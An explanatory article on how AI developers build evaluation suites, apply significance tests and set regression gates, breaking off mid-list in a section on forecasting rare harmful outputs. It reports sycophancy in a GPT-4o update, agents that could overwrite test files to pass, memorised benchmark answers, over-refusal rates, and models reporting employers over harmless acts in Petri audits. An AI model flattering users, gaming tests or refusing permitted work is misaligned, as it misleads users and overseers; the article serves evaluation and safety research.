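# Evaluation suites, significance tests and regression gates in AI model development

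## What are evaluation suites and regression gates for?

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that a developer runs on an AI model to measure what it can do, or how often it does something it should not. A regression gate is a rule that blocks the next training step or the release unless the model meets stated conditions on stated tests. The developer writes this rule before the results come in. The term "regression" comes from software engineering, where it means that a change has broken something that used to work.

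A programmer who fixes a bug edits a few lines and can often say which other parts of the program depend on them. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, all at once, and a round of training meant to improve mathematics can also change how the model writes French or how readily it refuses a question about medicines. So a developer with a new version (the candidate) that might replace the version in use (the incumbent) has to find out whether the candidate is better at what the change was for and whether it is worse at anything else that matters.

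### The decisions that tests inform

Few developers publish their whole process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) come close in *Olmo 3*, which describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the training data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models. Their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, which they estimate cost $2.75 million.

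Large training runs are so expensive that developers first use small models to avoid discovering late in the run that they chose poor training data. The Olmo team trained models of up to 1 billion weights and used their scores to choose the data for the large model. But a small model may do no better than guessing on mathematics or code, and the difference between two small models' scores may be no larger than the noise in the test.

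Next is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, in this case from a collection of 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining and two shorter stages on more selective data took about 47 of the 56 days. Tests on checkpoints help a developer decide whether to continue such a run and which checkpoint to carry forward. For one of the shorter stages, Ettinger and colleagues did two runs in parallel, merged models, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint.

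In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use tests to help choose between settings. For 36 hours, the Olmo team tried four learning rates side by side (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights). It then spent roughly 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers have to decide how long to continue. After the first Olmo 3 release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days and released the result as a new model. With the most capable models, developers can also face the decision of whether to start a run at all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August 2026 the company held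 back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

Someone must then decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps the company used at the time for updates to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. The model also had to score above a set threshold on safety tests. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. In April 2025 OpenAI decided to launch an update, but it began to reverse the rollout three days after completing it. The new version flattered users,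 endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI had no launch test that tracked this behaviour.

Developers face decisions of this sort for as long as the product exists. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each replacing a model that people were already using. A product can also change without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI's first fix for the April update was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Use can also reveal failures for which nobody had written a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model trained for long-running tasks, found during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and other controls, and then restored limited access.

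### Tasks, trials and graders

Terms differ somewhat from one developer to another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide of January 2026 from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a usable set. ("Eval" is the trade's short form of evaluation, and an agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser.)

In one coding example from the guide, an agent must fix a flaw in an application's login code that lets someone bypass the password check by leaving the password field empty. The code, the instructions and the criteria for success make up a *task*. Each attempt at it is a *trial*, and developers often run several trials of the same task because a model's output varies from run to run.

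A *grader* scores some aspect of the trial, and one task can have several. For the login repair, Anthropic lists:

- two small test programs, which check that the application rejects an empty password and a missing one;
- analysis tools that inspect the code for errors and security weaknesses without running it;
- a look in the security log for the record of a blocked login;
- a check that the agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests;
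- a language model that marks the quality of the code against a written rubric (a model in this role is a *judge*).

Most tasks need fewer graders than this. The guide includes them all for illustration and notes that, in practice, coding evaluations mostly rely on test programs for correctness and a rubric for quality. When a task has several graders, the developer also has to choose how to combine them. For a trial to pass, the developer can require every grader to pass it or a weighted total to reach a threshold.

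The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including everything the model wrote, each tool call and each result. The *outcome* is the state of the world, or of the test environment, when the trial ends. For example, an agent may finish with a confident message that the login page is now secure. That message is part of the transcript, but the outcome depends on whether the application still lets in a visitor with no password. A developer who grades only the message hasn't tested whether the page is secure.

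The *harness* is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the trials and adds up the scores. Anthropic divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs and scores the tests, and an agent harness, which lets the model act as an agent. Since an agent cannot work without an agent harness, its score always measures the model and that harness together. The same model may well score lower on coding if it is given a clumsier file editor.

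A *suite* is a collection of tasks with a common aim. A suite for a customer-support agent might cover refunds, cancellations and complaints that need a human. If the developer marks out the refund tasks in advance and scores them separately, they form a *slice* of the suite.

### What pass rate a suite should have

A pass rate of 30% can be welcome or alarming, depending on why the developer built the suite.

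A *capability suite* measures what a model can do. Its pass rate should start low, because tasks the model already passes can't show improvement. A *regression suite* checks whether the candidate still does what the incumbent did reliably. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means that something has probably broken. Developers may move capability tasks into the regression suite once a model passes them reliably. Anthropic recommends running automated tests at every change to an agent and every model upgrade, before users see the result.

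A *safety-behaviour suite* measures whether a model does things it should not, such as helping to plan an attack, or refuses things it should do, such as explaining which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. It needs both kinds of task, because a model that refused every request would get full marks on a suite made only of harmful ones. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searches when it should may produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team wrote questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple.

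The target pass rate on a safety-behaviour suite is near 100% on both sorts of task, but the developer has to decide how far below that a model can fall and still ship. The threshold can differ for each behaviour. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's tests of direct harm by malicious users could block a launch, while it used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress. After the GPT-4o reversal, it committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch too.

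### Two models and 500 tasks

This invented example illustrates the statistical terms. A developer has an incumbent model and a candidate model, and each attempts the same 500 pass/fail tasks once.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 370 | 40 | 410 |
| Incumbent fails | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The *mean score* is the average over all tasks. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it equals the share of tasks passed, which is 82.0% (410 of 500) for the incumbent and 79.0% (395 of 500) for the candidate. The two models had the same result on 435 tasks, so the 3-point gap comes entirely from the other 65, the *discordant* tasks, which include 40 that only the incumbent passed and 25 that only the candidate passed.

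The candidate scored lower on this run of the suite, but it may not be worse. The scores would have been somewhat different if the developer had written 500 other, equally good tasks. They might also differ if the same models attempted the same tasks again.

The *standard error* expresses how far a score typically strays from its true value through accidents of this kind. For a share $p$ of passes on $n$ unrelated tasks, with one trial each, the usual estimate is

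$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the incumbent, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 500}$, or about 1.7 percentage points. Halving it requires four times as many tasks, because $n$ is under a square root.

A *95% confidence interval* is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives this formula. The incumbent's interval is 78.6% to 85.4%. If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

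The true average depends on which questions the developer cares about. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards institute's publication on evaluation statistics in February 2026, separates accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy across all the similar questions it could have included. If the developer cares only about these 500 tasks, the only uncertainty comes from variation between repeated trials, so a correctly calculated interval is narrower. Two models can then differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence about the wider population of questions remains inconclusive. Most developers want to know about the wider population because their users will bring different tasks.

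The recipe also needs a large enough suite, because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that methods based on the theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but understate uncertainty on those with fewer than a few hundred. A suite of 500 questions is not far above that.

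To judge the gap between the two models, the developer needs a test of the difference itself. The candidate's 79.0% lies inside the incumbent's interval, but this does not show that nothing has changed. The interval describes only the incumbent's score and does not account for both models having attempted the same tasks.

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the two models are equally good and the gap between their scores is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a gap, and many people use 0.05 as the cutoff by convention. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the models are equally good.

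Any such threshold will sometimes give the developer the wrong verdict. A *false alarm* is a verdict of "changed" when nothing has changed. If a developer tests 100 changes that have no effect on performance against a threshold of 0.05, about five will set off false alarms, and a good candidate may go back for repairs it does not need. A *missed change* is a real change that the test fails to detect. If the change is a loss, users may get a worse model. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. A test with 80% power to detect a 3-point loss would catch about four in five such losses.

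More tasks give a suite more statistical power, and large losses are easier to detect than small ones, so "no significant difference" from a short suite can mean very little. Anthropic suggests calculating the power beforehand and adds that a suite with few questions may not be worth running on a particular pair of models.

Even if the developer does all this and becomes convinced that the candidate really is 3 points worse, the table isn't enough to decide whether to ship it. The candidate might cost half as much to run. The 25 tasks it gained might be the ones customers had been complaining about, or most of the 40 it lost might be security repairs like the login task. The decision depends largely on the *tolerance*, the largest loss that the developer decided in advance to accept. If nobody wrote one down, people can call the same 3 points noise or a regression depending on whether they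 like the candidate.

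## How are capability tasks chosen, and when do they become regression tests?

To build a capability suite, a developer first states the ability it should measure. The statement should be narrow enough to test, such as "Decides refund requests according to company policy and carries out the decision." "Good at customer support" is too vague, because one engineer may take it to mean a polite tone and another a correct refund. The developer then describes the population of tasks the statement covers (in the refund example, all the refund requests customers might send) and draws a sample from it.

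A suite's *construct validity* is the degree to which its scores are evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. A suite made only of refund requests that deserve approval has poor construct validity, because an agent that approves everything would get full marks without applying the policy.

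### How well published benchmarks measure what they name

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks, the published suites on which researchers compare models. They began with 46,114 papers from six machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine specialists checked those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

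Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they claimed to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested ("harmlessness", for instance, has many possible meanings). About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The specialists often had to use judgment. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on the 46 papers that two of them coded separately, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few points between these percentages therefore mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

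Sampling was a common weakness. In 12.3% of the papers, researchers took all their tasks from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some of them this way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. For the refund suite, the equivalent mistake would be to use whatever tickets one office had saved. A random sample of all tickets is better or, if some important kinds of request are rare, a random sample within each slice.

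Most tasks also require abilities that the developer did not mean to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. When a developer compares versions, fine-tuning that damages formatting can therefore look like a loss of reasoning ability. The review recommends testing the format separately and allowing retries.

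### Tasks that a capable model can pass

Anthropic suggests wording a task so that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes and could pass the task themselves. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that tasks could fall short of this standard. If the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular folder, an agent can write a correct script and still fail.

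The developer should also write a *reference solution*, a known answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and the graders accept at least one correct answer, though they may still reject other correct answers. When a strong current model fails a task 100 times out of 100, Anthropic first suspects that the task is broken, rather than that the model lacks the ability.

Cases where the agent should not act, such as a refund request that the policy forbids, can reward an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The grader counted an unchanged database as success for these tasks, so an agent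 that returned empty replies scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

The same paper sets out two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist, which also covers how to report results. Its items include clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, freezing the test environment and investigating odd results in pilot runs.

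When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, they found flaws of task validity in seven, flaws of outcome validity in seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. These are some of the score errors they uncovered:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software work) | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
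| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section (computer use) | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A command in the database log counts as a successful attack, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |

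The SWE-Lancer figure is the score a cheating agent could reach, and the OSWorld figure is how far a real agent's score fell short. A developer can catch some of these flaws with little effort by running an agent that does nothing on each new suite and investigating every task it passes.

At least one newer benchmark has adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reviews its compliance with each part and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

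### What audits found in three well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model has to fix the code for each task, and the tests that check its fix come largely from the maintainers' own fix. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

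That percentage is a share of 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. In all these tasks, the maintainers' repair served as the reference solution and passed the tests.

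A model that passed every sound task and failed the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 3 points of room for improvement rather than the apparent 19. A model that scored much higher than 83.6% would have had to guess or remember what the flawed tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken therefore applies to the whole public set, although the filter may have missed faults in the other 445 tasks.

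The best models had already reached 80.3% on a benchmark where only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. Lucky guesses and memorised solutions may account for other passes, but the audit gives no count of these.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found errors at a similar scale in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that the review had found errors in 42% of the full set. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026),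 an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied.

That is plausible, because a wrong answer key fails every model that solves the problem correctly. Such a task favours neither version in a comparison, but it doesn't help to tell them apart. Other flaws can favour the worse model. Anthropic describes tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the instructions set a target score but the grader passed only answers that exceeded it. Models that stopped at the target, as instructed, scored lower than models that ignored the instruction.

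### Saturation and contamination

A suite is *saturated* when the model passes every task that can be passed, but improvements become harder to detect before then. A candidate that halves the failures gains 25 points if the incumbent passes 50% of the tasks, but only 1.5 points if the incumbent passes 97%, and noise can easily hide a gain that small. According to Anthropic, Qodo, a company that makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed gains on longer tasks. Developers therefore need tasks of varied difficulty, including some that the current model rarely passes.

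*Contamination* means that the training data contains test material. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of the tasks, reworded tasks with the same meaning, and different tasks from the same source, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how heavy contamination affects benchmark scores. A small model fine-tuned on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples.

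Much smaller amounts of contamination can also raise scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) estimates that reworded test items occur naturally in training data at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. Fine-tuning at that rate raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. The gain appeared on held-out items, whose rewordings were not in the training data. So if a developer publishes only half of a benchmark, leaks from that half may still inflate scores on the private half.

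OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of these, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, and placed it in roughly the right release of the software.

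When a developer compares two versions of a model, contamination can create a false improvement or hide a regression. If only the candidate's training data contains the leaked tasks, the candidate looks better without being more capable. If both versions have memorised the answers, the candidate may keep passing after it has lost the underlying skill.

The usual defence against tasks leaking into training data is to keep some of them private. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems and normally reports scores on the rest, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. Developers who publish tasks can also lock the files with a password or add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets others filter the files out of their training data. A team can still overfit to private tasks by repeatedly choosing whichever change scores best on them, so it makes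 sense to save some tasks for release decisions.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom avoid leaked answers by using problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 from a list of 652, and a model must submit its proof in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems they tested, scored 3%. Because the problems had no reference solutions, a failure may only mean that nobody can solve the problem yet. The protection against leaks also ends once a problem is solved. Epoch AI lists 17 of the problems as solved since. None of the models it has tested has a knowledge cutoff late enough to include those solutions, but future models may.

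### From capability task to regression test

A model must pass a capability task reliably before the task moves into the regression suite, and one pass is not enough evidence of reliability. Suppose the developer in the invented example moved all 410 tasks that the incumbent passed into a regression suite. On those tasks, the incumbent's recorded score is 100% by construction, and the candidate's is 90.2% (370 of 410). The gap grows from 3 points to almost 10 because the suite includes the 40 tasks that only the incumbent passed and excludes the 25 that only the candidate passed. Some of the incumbent's 410 passes were probably also lucky, and it would fail those tasks on another run.

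Requiring a model to pass a task several times before the task enters the regression suite makes it less likely that an unreliable task gets in by luck. If a model passes a task with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it passes $k$ trials in a row with probability $p^k$. At a 75% pass rate, it passes three in a row 42% of the time, but ten in a row only about 6% of the time. Developers should also rerun the current model alongside each new candidate instead of relying on the scores used to admit the tasks.

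Failures in use are the other main source of regression tests. In a lesson for software teams, Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a permanent test for it. The lesson also gives an example of how such a suite can catch a harmful change that looks safe. An insurer's coding agent has a file of standing instructions, including one not to log full claims-system responses, which may contain personal data. Someone deletes that line to shorten the file, because an automated check already keeps fields marked as personal out of the logs. The agent then logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and telephone number. The automated check passes because nobody had marked that field as personal, but a separate check in the regression suite fails and blocks the change.

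An agent's failure can be hard to reproduce because the model may answer differently and outside data may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a tool that records a run and later replays it, executing new code at chosen points and taking everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions without calling a model. Replay is useful for testing a repair to the software around the model, but new trials are needed to show whether a new model would make the same mistake.

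Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend building each test around one observed mistake, such as an agent declaring its work finished without running the tests. A developer can then see what went wrong from a failed test, which isn't possible from a drop in an overall benchmark score. For a simple task, the grader can check that the agent took a particular step. For a complex task, they advise grading the result, because the agent may find a good approach that nobody expected.

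### How large the suite should be, and how to renew it

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures enough to start with, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A jump from 9 passes to 21 on a suite of 30 tasks is easy to see. Later changes have smaller effects, and a 3-point loss, like the one in the invented example, is less than one task out of 30.

Small suites can also miss regressions. If a change breaks 2% of what users do, a random sample of 50 tasks has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of containing none of the broken cases. Running the same 50 tasks more times would not help, so the developer needs different tasks.

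As the suite grows, it costs more to run, and the overall score becomes less informative because a loss in one area can disappear in the average. *CASPER* (2026) proposes grouping regression tests into slices of similar cases and using records of the agent's behaviour to decide on which slices a change is most likely to have worsened performance, so that the developer can test those first.

Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that an update to the documents the model searches can change its behaviour just as a new prompt can. The developer therefore needs to rerun the tests after these updates too. Such updates can also make a test obsolete. If the company changes its refund policy, the developer has to rewrite the old refund tasks, or a candidate that follows the new policy will fail them.

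## How is safety behaviour turned into tasks and scores?

Safety behaviour is a tendency, so its score has to reflect how often the model does something in the situations it will meet. Repairing a login flaw once in ten attempts shows that a model can do the job, but refusing to help plan an attack nine times out of ten doesn't show that it is safe, because anyone can ask ten times.

Developers need to know how failures are spread across requests, as well as the average failure rate. If a model gives dangerous help in 0.1% of trials, every harmful request might work once in a thousand attempts, or one request in a thousand might work every time. The second case is worse in one respect, because whoever finds the request that works can share it. At rates this low, a suite of a few hundred tasks may also record no failures.

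Developers split safety into many narrower behaviours and score each one separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes evaluations of mental-health conversations, hallucination, obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and behaviour when the model's search tool is broken.

### Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them

The simplest design uses two sets of single requests. One set contains requests that the model should not help with, and the other contains harmless requests on similar topics or in similar words. XSTest (2023) is an early public suite of this kind, and OR-Bench (2024) uses language models to generate the harmless lookalikes in large numbers. A grader decides whether each answer helps or refuses, which gives two scores:

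$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests the model helped with}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests the model refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

The developer has to read the two together, since refusing everything would bring the violation rate down to 0%.

Anthropic reported both rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, in its August 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). The share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 97.27% to 98.76%, so the violation rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The over-refusal rate went from 0.05% to 0.08%, with margins of error of 0.07 and 0.09 points. That difference is well within the margins of error, so the new model became safer on this test without a clear increase in needless refusals.

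A suite on which models score near 99% has little room left to show improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes experimental sets of harder requests, both harmful and benign.

Later cards show that one rate can improve while the other worsens. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the reverse for Claude Opus 5.5. Tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Averaging the two rates could make either model look unchanged.

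The trade-off doesn't always hold, though. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Breaking results into slices matters as much in a safety suite as in a capability suite. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5's safety results improved for biological weapons but got worse for surveillance and influence operations.

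Counting refusals is a crude way to score an answer. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, evaluators also check whether the model offers a safe alternative. If someone asks about mixing household cleaners, a warning may help them more than a flat refusal.

### Questions in which only the user's opinion changes

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A single answer seldom reveals it, because a model that praises a business plan might have praised it whatever the user thought. The developer therefore submits the same plan twice, changing only whether the user says they love it or doubt it. Any difference between the two assessments is then due to the user's opinion.

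Scoring can be exact when the questions are factual. Suppose the candidate in the invented example answers 200 questions correctly when the user expresses no view. The developer then asks the same questions again, adding to each a sentence in which the user suggests a particular wrong answer. The candidate now gives the suggested wrong answer to 18 of the questions, or 9%.

Some of those 18 might have gone wrong anyway, so the developer also asks the questions again in their original wording, without the user's opinion, and counts how often the candidate gives the same wrong answers. If it does so on 4 questions (2%), the effect of the user's opinion is about 7 percentage points.

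A model could get a perfect score on this test by contradicting everyone. The suite therefore needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong, just as a refusal suite needs harmless requests. Anthropic reported that sycophancy had markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5, but qualified the finding with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

The same design can test other biases. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested whether a model favours itself when it is supposed to judge neutrally. The test measures how much more often the model chooses an option once that option is tied to its own identity. Gupta and colleagues ran their own version on four Claude models, with three suites of 50 scenarios per model, and the models ranked in the same order as in Anthropic's original test. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when allowed to reason for longer,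 mostly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

### Scenarios run by an auditing model

Some failures develop only over a conversation or a long piece of work. Business Standard reports that a paper Anthropic published in November 2026 criticises single-prompt tests and refusal rates for missing these failures. Writing long scenarios by hand is slow, and a fixed script stops working when the model does something the writer did not expect, so developers now give much of this work to another model.

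Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool for such audits. The input is a *seed instruction*, a paragraph describing a situation and what to probe for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a financial adviser's AI assistant discovers that tomorrow's update will make it push high-risk investments on all clients. An auditing model plays the user, invents the files and tool-call results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

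Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. To limit the influence of any one auditor or judge, it used five models in both roles, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored best on most dimensions. Their scores for cooperation with misuse were half those of earlier Claude models.

Reading the transcripts also revealed behaviour that a score alone would not explain. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

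Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparison. If only 11 of the 111 instructions give a model any reason to deceive a user, a model that deceives at every opportunity will average about 0.1 out of 1 for deception. Adding instructions on other subjects would also change the average. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set of instructions to 181, so a developer who upgrades the tool has to rerun the incumbent model as well as the candidate. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

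Petri looks for unexpected behaviour across many situations, while Bloom, built by Gupta and colleagues, measures one behaviour in depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model generates scenarios meant to bring it out, plays the user and simulates the tools. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the *elicitation rate* is the share that score 7 or more.

To check that this rate measures something real, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave oddly, for example to flatter users or become ever more cheerful. They ran 50 scenarios on each altered model and 50 on the same model without the instruction, and repeated this three times. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as much as the altered one in the transcripts.

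The scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 40% does not predict that 40% of real conversations will go wrong. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. The growing cheerfulness raised the average score by about 6 points when Claude Opus 4.1 or most other models played the user, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. A developer comparing two versions should therefore hold the auditor, the judge and all settings constant. Even then, Bloom cannot guarantee the word-for-word control that the opinion tests need, because it writes new scenarios on each run.

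### What a clean run shows about rare failures

Suppose the developer gives the candidate 300 harmful requests, one trial each, and it refuses them all. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that 300 refusals prove the model never fails. The formula is also unreliable when the measured rate is close to zero. For example, the over-refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.08% plus or minus 0.09 points, a range that includes negative rates.

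A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean run surprising. If the model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

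| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, and only if the trials are independent. As with regression tasks, trying 30 requests ten times each cannot replace trying 300 different requests.

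Rare failures also make versions hard to compare. If the current version fails on average once in 1,000 trials, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A candidate that fails twice as often still has a 55% chance. A clean run from each version is therefore only weak evidence that the failure rate has stayed the same.

### Forecasting failures that the suite is too small to contain

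Bounding a failure rate at one in a million requires about 3 million trials with no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extrapolate from far fewer trials. A request that the model usually refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the model's probability for each token.

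The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each request in the suite, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a request is (one in 100, one in 1,000).
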